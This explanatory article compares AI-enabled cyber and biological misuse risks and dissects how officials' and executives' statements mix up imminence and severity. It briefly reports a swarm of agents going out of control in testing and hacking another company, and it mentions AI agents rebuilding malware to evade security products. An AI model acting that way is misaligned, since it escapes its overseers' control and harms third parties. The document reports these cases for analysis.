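# Imminence and severity in rankings of AI-enabled cyber and biological risk

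## The two risks, and what "first" and "worst" can mean

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI systems to do harm, and a misuse channel is a route by which people could do such harm. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper names biological, chemical and cyber risk as the main worries of AI companies and of AI governance institutes in the United States and Britain. In the cyber channel, an attacker breaks into, spies on or disables computer systems. In the biological channel, an attacker releases a pathogen or a toxin. Some people claim that one of these two comes first and that the other is worst. Both words have several meanings, and the ranking can depend on which meaning the speaker intends.

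### What AI adds to each kind of attack

In a cyberattack, an AI system can do much of the work itself. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, explains that AI can find a weakness, write the code to exploit it, combine software tools and operate directly inside digital systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.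 Anthropic thinks the speed and breadth that AI adds to every stage of an attack are a greater danger than its discovery of new exploits. The company selected its most notable cases, so they show what attackers can do with AI but are a poor guide to the typical attempt.

AI can advise on design, planning and troubleshooting, but a biological attack also requires someone to obtain materials, gain access to equipment and make laboratory procedures work. People disagree about how much the advice helps. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, an article by a bioengineering researcher in War on the Rocks, takes a position between those who expect AI to invent a civilisation-ending virus and those who expect it to add nothing to what the best human experts can do. According to the article, AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing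 viruses, but they cannot invent a virus from nothing or remove the need for biological supplies.

All of this depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with doing it without AI. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift so that the person without AI still has a search engine, published papers and ordinary software. They propose testing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They then divide people's performance with AI by their performance without it, so 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people alone score zero, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning that AI has made an incapable person capable.

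A ratio hides the starting point, though. An attacker whose chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 gets the same fivefold uplift as one whose chance rises from 10% to 50%, but the two are very different threats. Success is also hard to define. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and argues for taking several measurements along a laboratory protocol instead of a single one at the end. Volunteers in that study mostly managed the protocol without AI, which left little room to measure a benefit from AI.

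Researchers also use "uplift" for different quantities. In its misuse report, Anthropic uses it to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without, judged by speed, scale and depth. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that outside safety research the word can cover any gain in human performance, harmful or not. A figure for cyber uplift may therefore not be comparable to one for biological uplift.

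### How policy attention moved

Officials paid attention to biological risk early. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post, says the biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande briefed US officials in 2023 on how AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought future AI might produce biological weapons that could threaten millions, though nobody knew what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. The overview *Bioweapons* reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic had tightened safeguards on one model because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI had warned that its next models might give novices meaningful help.

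Cyber risk began to draw more attention than biological risk in 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit weaknesses in the software that power grids, financial networks and hospitals rely on. SecureBio credits the model with putting AI cyber capability at the top of the US AI policy agenda. Biological misuse drew less attention partly because the known examples came from research settings, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It regained some attention in the autumn, when Anthropic disclosed five cases of suspect biological research and Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. The order in which risks cause alarm is poor evidence of the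 order in which they occur. Biology dominated the early warnings, but Anthropic had documented largely autonomous cyberattacks by the end of 2025.

### Three events that can come "first"

A claim that one risk comes first is incomplete unless it specifies an event. The capability date is when a model can first give serious help. The first-use date is when someone first uses such help to do harm. The first-catastrophe date is when such use first causes a catastrophe, so it depends on a threshold for what counts as one. In a study that Casper discusses in the Harvard Gazette interview, he and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center set that threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

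| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date | In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit weaknesses in the software of critical infrastructure | In 2026 the same model probably passes Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic training to make known weapons |
| First-use date | By November 2025 a suspected state-sponsored group has used AI to run autonomous intrusions | The day someone first harms people with a pathogen or toxin made with AI help |
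| First-catastrophe date | The first AI-assisted attack to cost more than $1 billion | The first AI-assisted release to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |

In the cyber column, harm (2025) comes before capability (2026) because weaker models were already useful to attackers. None of the intrusions in Anthropic's report involved a Mythos-class model. The capability date falls in 2025 or earlier if "serious help" means automating most of a break-in, but Mythos is the better marker if it means finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

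Biology has the same difficulty. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos, describes the threshold as significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and lists novel weapons separately. SecureBio evidently has a higher threshold in mind, since it still describes biology's "Mythos moment" as something to prepare for.

First use in biology is less clear than the table suggests. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes Anthropic's five cases as research that "could potentially aid" weapons development, and such research falls short of an attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a weapons project or deployed a pathogen. That finding covers only agents acting alone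 and leaves open what people have done with AI as an assistant.

The Harvard Gazette treats the first big AI-enabled tragedy as still to come. But the Belfer definition covers only terrorism, so it would exclude a billion-dollar extortion campaign by ordinary criminals.

Under one fixed standard of serious help, the three events in a channel can only happen in that order or at the same time, but the gaps between them can differ greatly. Cyber help turns into harm quickly because the model's work and the target are both digital, while laboratory work should lengthen the wait in biology. The gap between use and catastrophe may well be longer in cyber. Attackers can use AI for years in thefts and intrusions that never reach a catastrophic scale, whereas the first successful release of a pathogen that spreads between people might itself be a catastrophe. So one channel could reach capability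 and use first but catastrophe second.

### Four measures of "worst"

Someone who calls a risk the worst may be thinking of its worst conceivable case. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses this measure. It names bioweapons as its greatest concern among new weapons and judges that even the most damaging cyberattacks would not approach an extinction-level event, though it adds that a cyberattack might set off nuclear weapons or give a group the information it needs for a bioweapon. Yellman (2000), in *The Three Facets of Risk*, observes that analysts often read "severity" as the greatest possible loss, which can make their conclusions far too pessimistic or far too optimistic. They can be too pessimistic because the greatest loss may be extremely rare, and too optimistic when the greatest loss is modest but happens year after year.

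Someone else may mean the average harm if an event happens, regardless of how likely it is. A third possibility is expected harm over a horizon, the period over which one counts the risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual engineering version, which multiplies the probability of an undesired event, generally per year, by its consequences to get a figure in units such as euros per year. An insurer or a civil-defence planner might care most about the chance of exceeding some very high loss.

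These measures can rank risks differently even when everyone accepts the same facts. Suppose two risks, P and Q, can each produce at most one event in the next ten years. Both are invented, and neither stands for cyber or biology. P has a 20% chance of an event, which would kill 1,000 people. Q has a 50% chance of an event, which would have a 99% chance of killing 10 people and a 1% chance of killing 50,000.

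| Measure | P | Q | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the worst conceivable case | 1,000 | 50,000 | Q |
| Average deaths if an event happens | 1,000 | about 510 | P |
| Expected deaths over ten years | 200 | about 255 | Q |
| Chance of more than 500 deaths | 20% | 0.5% | P |
| Chance of more than 10,000 deaths | 0% | 0.5% | Q |

The last two rows use the same measure and differ only in the threshold. Two people who agree on every probability here, and agree that the tail is what matters, could still rank the risks in opposite orders if they chose different thresholds.

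### What a date leaves out

A definition from nuclear-era risk analysis combines the measures. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define risk through three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer consists of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the full list of answers. If an analyst sorts the list by damage and adds up the probabilities starting from the most damaging scenario, the resulting curve gives the chance of at least each level of damage.

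Each meaning of "worst" corresponds to a feature of this curve. The worst conceivable case is its far end. Expected harm is its mean, and dividing the mean by the chance of any damage gives the average harm if an event happens. The probability of exceeding a high loss is a single point on it. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They also allow damage to have several dimensions, such as lives and property, which matters for a comparison in which one channel may cause mainly financial harm.

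Critics of a famous reactor safety study had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a row to the list for everything nobody has thought of and asking what probability it deserves. AI is so new that this row probably deserves more than a small probability. They also distinguish risk from hazard, which is the list of scenarios and damages without the probabilities. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than in a liner. In their terms, a statement about the worst conceivable biological attack is a statement about hazard.

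Now take the claim that AI-enabled cyberattacks come first, and put the three questions to it.

- What can happen? The claim names a channel and no scenario. Stolen passenger records and a regional blackout would both qualify.
- How likely is it? An order of arrival leaves this mostly open. A forecaster can think that a cyber catastrophe would precede a biological one and also think that neither is likely this decade.
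- What are the consequences? A capability date or a first-use date gives no figure. A first-catastrophe date gives a minimum, because the harm must pass the threshold, but no idea of how far past it the harm would go.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos shows how a risk can have an early date but a low probability. According to *CB Threat Models*, the company judged that the model had likely crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but still put the catastrophic risk in that category at "very low but not negligible". It had added safeguards, including classifiers that screen use of the model in real time. The two judgments are consistent, whether or not one trusts the risk estimate.

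Dates do affect probability when the horizon is short. Suppose that serious AI help exists today in one channel and will arrive in the other in three years, and that both then produce attacks at the same steady rate. Over the next year, AI adds nothing to the danger from the later channel. Over ten years, the later channel produces attacks for seven years instead of ten, so its late start reduces the expected number of attacks by only 30%. A modestly higher rate, or greater harm per attack, could offset that reduction. The effect of a short horizon may be part of why people so easily treat "first" as "riskiest". Risk can simply mean the probability of failure in a given time frame, as Paté-Cornell (2025) notes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. For someone who uses the word that way and looks only one year ahead, "first" and "riskiest" mean nearly the same thing.

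### "The nearest-term catastrophic risk"

The phrase "the nearest-term catastrophic risk" can mean either the soonest of the catastrophic risks or the most catastrophic of the near-term ones. Kaplan once told an audience of risk analysts that half the problems in the world come from people using the same words with different meanings. In *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), he recalls that their own society appointed a committee to define "risk", and that it gave up after four years.

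Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects an AI-assisted cyberattack costing $2 billion in 2027 and an AI-assisted biological attack killing 20,000 people in 2029. Both pass the Belfer threshold. The cyberattack is then the soonest catastrophic risk. If "near" means within five years, the biological attack is the most catastrophic near risk, assuming that 20,000 deaths outweigh $2 billion. With the same beliefs, the forecaster could therefore rank either attack first, depending on whether they rank by date or by severity.

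The two readings agree under other definitions. If "near" means within two years, only the cyberattack qualifies, so it is the answer under both readings. If "catastrophic" means at least 10,000 deaths, the cyberattack no longer qualifies and the answer is the biological attack. A listener therefore needs to know which reading the speaker intends, what threshold the speaker uses for "catastrophic", and how long a period "near" covers.

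Surveys can have the same gap. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours summarises, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. Of these researchers, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The survey team acknowledged that respondents might find a scenario concerning because it was especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that the results could not show which.

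## Reading a public statement about the nearest or gravest risk

Survey answers give a reader little information. A speech, essay or interview usually gives more, because the speaker or writer has chosen particular words for time and harm and has often given reasons. A reader can sort most such statements in four steps.

1. Underline the time words, such as "already", "imminent" or "months away". Underline the harm words separately: "catastrophic", "world-shaking", "millions".
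2. Name the event behind each word. A time word may refer to a capability, a first use or a first catastrophe, and a harm word to any of the measures of "worst". Where the speaker names no event, list the candidates instead of choosing one.
3. Ask what evidence the speaker offers for the date, and then what evidence for the harm. A test of a model can support a capability date, but it cannot show how many people an attack would kill.
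4. Reverse the order of arrival, change nothing else, and see whether the conclusion survives.

A reader can test whether a claim about severity depends on timing by imagining the order of the risks reversed. If a commentator concludes that cyberattacks are the graver danger, the reader can imagine a world in which people have been using AI in biological attacks since 2025 and AI-assisted cyberattacks are still two years away, with each kind of attack exactly as harmful as in ours. If the commentator's reasons still support the conclusion in that world, they are about harm; otherwise, the commentator has inferred the harm from the date.

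Some conclusions should change when the dates do. Advice to hospitals to replace old software this year, for example, rightly depends on when attackers will have better tools. The test shows what a conclusion depends on, but the reader still has to judge whether it should. For a conclusion about timing, the reader can swap the harms instead and ask whether the speaker would still expect a biological attack within two years if such an attack could kill only ten people.

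### Four steps that do not follow

How soon a threat arrives doesn't show how much harm each attack causes. Criminals already use AI to break into networks, but that alone doesn't make cyberattacks the gravest form of AI misuse. A speaker can support that claim by stating a time period and estimating the harm over it.

The reverse inference is that the gravest risk is also the nearest. A listener who hears that a pathogen could kill millions might conclude that an attack is close. The size of the harm can affect the timing only through people's choices, for example if some attackers want as many deaths as possible and choose their weapon accordingly. Amodei makes roughly that argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he expects the motive to arise "sooner or later", which doesn't imply that it will arise soon.

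A third inference is that a type of attack is more likely to be catastrophic because it has already happened. Past attacks are good evidence about future attacks of the same size, so after a hundred data thefts, another is nearly certain. Those thefts are much weaker evidence about a national blackout, because attackers would need different targets and skills, and a reason to cause one. They are still some evidence, since they show that willing attackers exist and that the tools work.

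A period without incidents is evidence against a serious risk only to the extent that the risk would have produced an incident by now. If a certain kind of attack happened once every 20 years on average, there would be an 86% chance of seeing none in any three-year period, so three years without an attack do little to distinguish that risk from no risk at all. Homeland Security Newswire avoids dismissing a risk because it has not yet been seen. It found no public evidence of an AI agent pursuing a biological weapon on its own, but it says the lack of a documented case "should not end the inquiry" and asks whether agents are lowering the practical barriers between wanting a weapon and having one.

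### Amodei in January 2026

Amodei's January essay is a good place to practise, because he keeps the questions apart himself.

| His words | What they refer to | What he offers in support |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led cyberattacks "have actually happened in the wild" | First use, cyber | Attacks at a large scale, including state-sponsored espionage |
| Models are "likely now approaching the point" of taking a non-biologist through the whole process | Capability, biology | Anthropic's tests from mid-2025, in which models perhaps doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several areas |
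| Attacks "the instant it becomes widely possible" | The gap between capability and first use, biology | He would bet against this, since many violent people lack the patience or would find the weapon unappealing |
| "casualties potentially in the millions or more" | Harm from a major attack, biology | Some agents could kill that many after a determined effort to spread them |

AI-enabled cyberattacks, then, clearly came first. Amodei still writes that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about". He says less about cyber because he thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, certainly at the scale of biological attacks, and because he thinks defenders have at least some hope of keeping up with attackers. Neither reason depends on which kind of attack came first, so his conclusion doesn't either.

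Only the point about deaths concerns severity, though. It also leaves out financial losses, so a reader who weighs them heavily might accept it and still rank the two risks differently. The point about defenders concerns how much harm people can prevent. Amodei thinks biology favours the attacker because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment quickly for huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful about cyber, where he thinks defence could keep up "if we invest in it properly", but that reassurance depends on the investment. The same point could also support spending on cyber defence early, which is a separate matter from which risk is worse.

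His bet against an immediate biological attack is consistent with his fear of one, because the fear is about what millions of people might do over a few years. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 million people could carry out an attack with AI help and that each has a 1 in 50 million chance per year of doing so. The chance of an attack is then under 1% in the first month but about 39% over five years. Someone with these beliefs should bet against an attack next month and still worry a great deal about the next five years.

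Most of the uncertainty is in the second of those invented figures. Amodei argues that ability and motive rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the loner who would like to kill at random lacks the skill, which AI could give him. Amodei says the best objection to his view is that bad actors may simply not use what AI makes possible, but he replies that this is flimsy protection because the motive "only has to materialize once". That is a fair reason not to dismiss the risk, but his ranking also needs at least a rough estimate of how often the motive will materialise, and this argument doesn't provide one.

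### Amodei in June 2026: biology "may soon follow"

Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the cyber risks of Mythos-class models would not be the last, that "biological risks may soon follow", and that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind. This statement is harder to classify because "risks" doesn't refer to a specific event.

The parallel with cyber suggests that by "risk" he means a capability, because he presents the discovery of what Mythos Preview could do as the arrival of cyber risk and mentions no catastrophe. But Anthropic had judged that the same model had probably already crossed its threshold for help with known biological weapons. His sentence could therefore refer to a more demanding capability, to actual attempts, or, more loosely, to a danger that the public can no longer overlook.

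Amodei says that AI has made gains in biology similar to those in coding, so he can be read as treating Mythos as evidence about the general pace of AI, which showed first in cyber. This is a better reading than the hostile one, in which he argues that biology must come next because cyber came first, and it doesn't depend on the order in which the risks arrive. Mythos is still only indirect evidence about biology, and weaker than a test of what models can do there.

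He doesn't say which risk is worse. He proposes mandatory third-party testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government would have the power to block a model that fails. The order of the list isn't evidence of a ranking, because the legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published in the same month puts biological weapons first and offensive cyber operations second.

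Reversing the dates does not change the four-area proposal, but it does affect when he wants binding rules. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that legislators could not yet aim rules at the real dangers, and Anthropic went on to support only transparency laws. He now wants binding laws because "the risks are clearly here". This inference is not faulty, since a conclusion about when to regulate may properly depend on dates. Press coverage did not always introduce a faulty inference either. Free Press Journal reported that the cyber threat had arrived, and kept both "I believe" and "may" when it quoted the sentence on biology.

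### Altman and the "world-shaking" cyberattack

In April 2026, news sites reported a forecast by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. LatestLY ran the headline *Sam Altman Warns AI Could Trigger ‘World-Shaking Cyberattack’ This Year*, but the words in quotation marks are not Altman's.

In Axios' video interview with Sam Altman, *OpenAI's warning*, the interviewer, Mike Allen, supplies both the severity and the timing of the predicted attack. Allen says that he and a colleague have often heard from AI companies that there could well be a world-shaking cyberattack this year, and that it sounds as if Altman agrees. Altman replies, "I think that's totally possible", and says that avoiding it will take a tremendous amount of work. The wording here comes from automatic captions.

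Allen's premise had also appeared earlier. In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". A reader who saw that report and then the LatestLY headline might count them as two separate forecasts of the same disaster. Altman's agreement adds some evidence, since he knows what his own company's models can do. But he agreed only that a scenario someone else had described was "totally possible", which is also true of an event with a 2% chance.

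Earlier in the conversation, he volunteered a milder view: he suspected that the next year would bring "significant threats we have to mitigate" from cyber. He gave a definite time frame, but he spoke only of threats that need mitigation and didn't say how much damage they could do.

Axios was more careful than LatestLY. Its own column of 6 April (Axios, 2026) presented the phrase as something Axios had already told its readers and then gave Altman's reply, but it made two smaller changes. It placed the sentence about the next year directly after "totally possible", as if Altman had been expanding on his answer, although he had said it before Allen brought up the phrase. It also reported that Altman had called cyberattacks and biological attacks the "two most immediate threats". In the interview he introduced them as the main areas that OpenAI tracks under its preparedness framework, its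 policy for dangerous capabilities, and a company can track a danger for years before it becomes immediate.

The paraphrase is defensible, because Altman also made biology sound close. He said the prospect of terrorist groups trying to create new pathogens with AI was "no longer a theoretical thing", or would not be theoretical for much longer. He thinks the danger is delayed while the strongest models are in the hands of fairly responsible companies, which can contain it with training and filters. They lose that control once open-source models, which anyone can obtain and run, become very good at biology. His timeline for biological risk therefore depends more on when such models appear than on what OpenAI's own models can do.

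Asked in the interview what gap needs closing this year, Altman pointed to cybersecurity and called biosecurity "another really important one", but he never said which kind of attack would be worse. His main conclusion was that society has to become more resilient because AI companies cannot provide safety alone. That conclusion would hold whichever danger came first.

### What the Five Eyes agencies put "months" away

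The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026, the heads of their cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, which the US National Security Agency published as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The word "months" appears twice in the warning.

The agencies first write that they expect the most advanced AI models to exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Later they write that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". The first timeline is for a change in AI capability, while the second is for how long a company's planning assumptions remain valid. They also write that breaches "will occur", without giving a date, and that good preparation can stop them from growing into "major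 operational and financial crises".

Regan's CNN report, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, opens by saying that models that could "overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses" are months away. The agencies did not predict that defences would be overwhelmed. Regan quotes their own sentence further down, where readers can see the difference. Her opening is a possible inference, because some defences will fail soon if attackers' tools change within months and many organisations are slow to respond. But it leaves out the agencies' claim that AI will transform defence on the same schedule.

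The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) has a different fault. It puts AI-powered attacks in the future, though the agencies wrote that adversaries "are already using AI". Presumably the editors meant attacks using stronger future models, but a reader who took the headline literally would think that AI had not yet played a part in any attack.

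The Australian Signals Directorate's summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), uses "months" only for outdated assumptions. The harms it lists are operational disruption, financial loss, exposure of sensitive data and regulatory penalties. These are concerns for company directors, which fits the intended audience. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's version of the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* has a longer title that ends with "why leaders must act now".

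The agencies cite no test result or incident to support their estimate of "months". They may well have evidence that they cannot publish, but a reader has to trust their judgement. The statement never mentions biology, so anyone who cites it to show that cyber is the greater danger is adding a ranking of their own.

Regan also quotes Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who takes the message to be that breaches are "not a matter of if, but when". That is surely right for breaches, which can be as small as one intruder in one company's files. But a forecaster who applies the phrase to catastrophes takes false comfort from it, because whether they will happen at all is still an open question.

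### The pathogen that AI leaders fear

Axios journalists say they privately ask almost every AI leader which AI risk worries them most. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of 24 July 2026, almost all of them name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly for anyone to stop. The column calls this scenario plausible but adds, "This isn't a likely scenario."

Without the disclaimer, this could easily have become a case of assuming that the worst risk is also the soonest. The only words about time describe a race, in which someone might create the pathogen before governments and industry have perfected detection and prevention, and they don't include a year. The fear would also be the same if the order of arrival were reversed, because it is about how a disease spreads.

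The harm side is harder to interpret because "worries you most" has the same ambiguity as the survey question about concern. The charitable reading is that these leaders think a pandemic from a deliberate release is improbable but bad enough to outweigh more probable harms. Nobody can check that without knowing what odds they have in mind, and the column gives neither names nor numbers for the private answers, although several heads of AI companies had publicly signed a letter about AI-derived bioweapons the month before. The column also cites a survey of 272 researchers, but the odds it quotes cover AI-enabled weapons and mass harm generally, so they don't measure the fear of a pathogen.

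Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios's cybersecurity newsletter that an AI attack could equal "several nuclear bombs being used to totally paralyze another country". Taken as a claim about deaths, this contradicts Amodei. But Panetta says "paralyze", so he may be measuring harm by how far a country stops functioning. He is also describing what AI "could" make possible, which is a worst case, and he gives no probability for it. Other former officials in the same newsletter thought a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous as one big one, if the attacks wiped data on an unprecedented scale or shut companies down. These officials are adding up harm over time, which is a different measure from Panetta's.

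### Warnings from the autumn of 2026

A swarm of OpenAI's agents went out of control during testing and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. When Altman spoke to Axios (2026) after the hack, in September 2026, he based his call for caution on the speed of progress and on models becoming superhuman in many of their abilities. He could easily have used the hack to argue that a harm already seen could become catastrophic, but he declined to rest his case on a single incident that people could "project all sorts of things onto". He did not compare cyber risk with biological risk.

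Amodei drew more from the same incident. Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, a roundup in Business Standard from November 2026, reports his warning that a more capable group of such agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months. They would use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The warning, unusually, includes both a date and a size. But the agents in this scenario act against the wishes of the people who built them, so it isn't a case of AI misuse and belongs in a different comparison, even though Rai's headline includes the words "what tech leaders fear about AI misuse".

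The roundup also covers Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who spoke in Dublin in October. He called the recent incidents early warning shots and said that major ones could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments fail to strengthen their security. "As early as" gives the start of a range and leaves the expected date open, and a headline could easily omit the condition about security. "Major" is undefined here. He may be partly inferring catastrophe from smaller events, but he also says that today's systems cannot yet do damage on the scale that may become possible, so his argument also depends on AI improving.

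Bill Gates said in the autumn that AI had crossed several thresholds during the year, including one for biological attack. The threshold that concerned him most was whether an AI can design a weapon capable of killing millions. The timing he gave is for AI's capabilities, and the millions of deaths are what an attack might cause if someone carried it out. A hasty reader could combine the two into a claim that millions are in danger this year.

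Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that Gates's threshold is about design, and that the next one that matters is whether AI can carry a design into the physical world, where he thinks the old barriers still stand. He also objects to both usual reactions to Anthropic's five cases of suspect research: that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly accessible, and that the safeguards worked and all is well. Neither reaction addresses what the AI could and could not have helped the people involved to do.

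Panjabi learned in government to decide in advance which event would signal an emergency. In 2023 the H5N1 bird flu virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal a real emergency, and surveillance data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases.

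### A forecast about biology from 2023

Three years before Mythos, the near-term warning was about biology. In his July 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) divided AI risks into three groups. Short-term risks such as bias and misinformation were already present or about to be, and long-term risks included threats to humanity from autonomous systems. He wanted the senators to look at the medium term, two to three years ahead, when people might misuse AI for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology".

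Amodei's evidence came from six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

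When he spoke at the hearing, he made the same forecast without the condition, according to the U.S. Senate record, although he mentioned a moment later that Anthropic had introduced safeguards in its own models. He also told the senators that the medium-term risks presented an "alarming combination of imminence and severity". The two words describe different things, since the capability is imminent and a large-scale attack is severe. A listener could still have thought he was forecasting large-scale attacks in two to three years, which he never did.

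The forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic's assessments moved in the direction he had predicted, from the stricter safeguards of mid-2025 to the judgment on Mythos in 2026. By the company's own measures, the extrapolation was fairly accurate.

Other evidence is less favourable. SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 experiment in which novices did laboratory work with the help of AI. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, in Homeland Security News Wire, reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices were held back by more than their lack of hands-on skill. "Incompletely and unreliably" was apparently still a fair description two years after the testimony, at least when beginners were asking. The models in that experiment date from the start of the window or before, and their successors are much stronger,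 so the result cannot settle what was true in July 2026. But in October 2026 one of the signs Panjabi listed as still watching for was proof that AI had substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous biological work requires, so he presumably did not think it had happened yet.

The claim about "all the missing pieces" has not been proven publicly, and the best support for it comes from Anthropic, the company that made the forecast. The absence of a known AI-assisted biological attack doesn't count against Amodei, because he predicted a capability rather than an attack, and only if there were no safeguards. Anthropic and some other companies did add safeguards, so his forecast as written is almost impossible to test on publicly available models.

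He also singled out biology as the greater worry without predicting that it would come first, so it would be unfair to fault him for getting the order wrong because autonomous cyber intrusions came before any known AI-assisted biological attack. In his written testimony, he named cybersecurity among the areas where he feared misuse on a grand scale over the same two to three years, and he asked for biology, cyber and radiological materials to share top priority in testing.

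## Establishing which risk comes first

Amodei was forecasting a capability. Anyone who wants to know whether cyber or biology comes first also has to date the first harmful use and the first catastrophe, and the answer changes from one event to the next. This was the public record in early October 2026:

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | February 2026: first model that OpenAI treats as "High". September 2026: first model that it rates "Critical" | May 2025: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. July 2025: first product that OpenAI treats as "High". September 2026: its GPT-6 Astra model still scores below its markers for "Critical" |
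| First use | By June 2025 with people directing the intrusions, and by September 2025 with AI doing most of the work | No publicly confirmed case |
| First catastrophe | None publicly documented | None publicly documented |

Considering only Claude Mythos Preview would put both capability dates in 2026. The dates used here are when developers announced stronger safeguards or a higher rating. Biology came first by that measure, but cyber came first in actual use.

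### What the developers' designations date

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft that it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. High is the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's framework, below Critical.

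Cyber followed in 2026. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but short of High. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, describes its successor as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in that field. Biology thus reached High about seven months before cyber in OpenAI's framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first Critical rating.

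A designation is a decision about safeguards, though, and a company can make it before it knows what the model can do. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and that it might loosen the protections later. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) nevertheless presented the precaution as a finding, telling readers that the designation "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices.

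OpenAI's first High in cyber was a precaution too, in nearly the same words, so caution alone can't explain the seven months. The definitions explain more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them out roughly as follows:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a person |
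| Cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful weaknesses | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or devises and executes novel attacks from a broad goal |

Whether a model counts as High depends on what a person can do with its help in biology, and on what it can do by itself in cyber. A model that can complete a whole operation without a person can count as High in cyber, but the nearest equivalent in biology counts as Critical.

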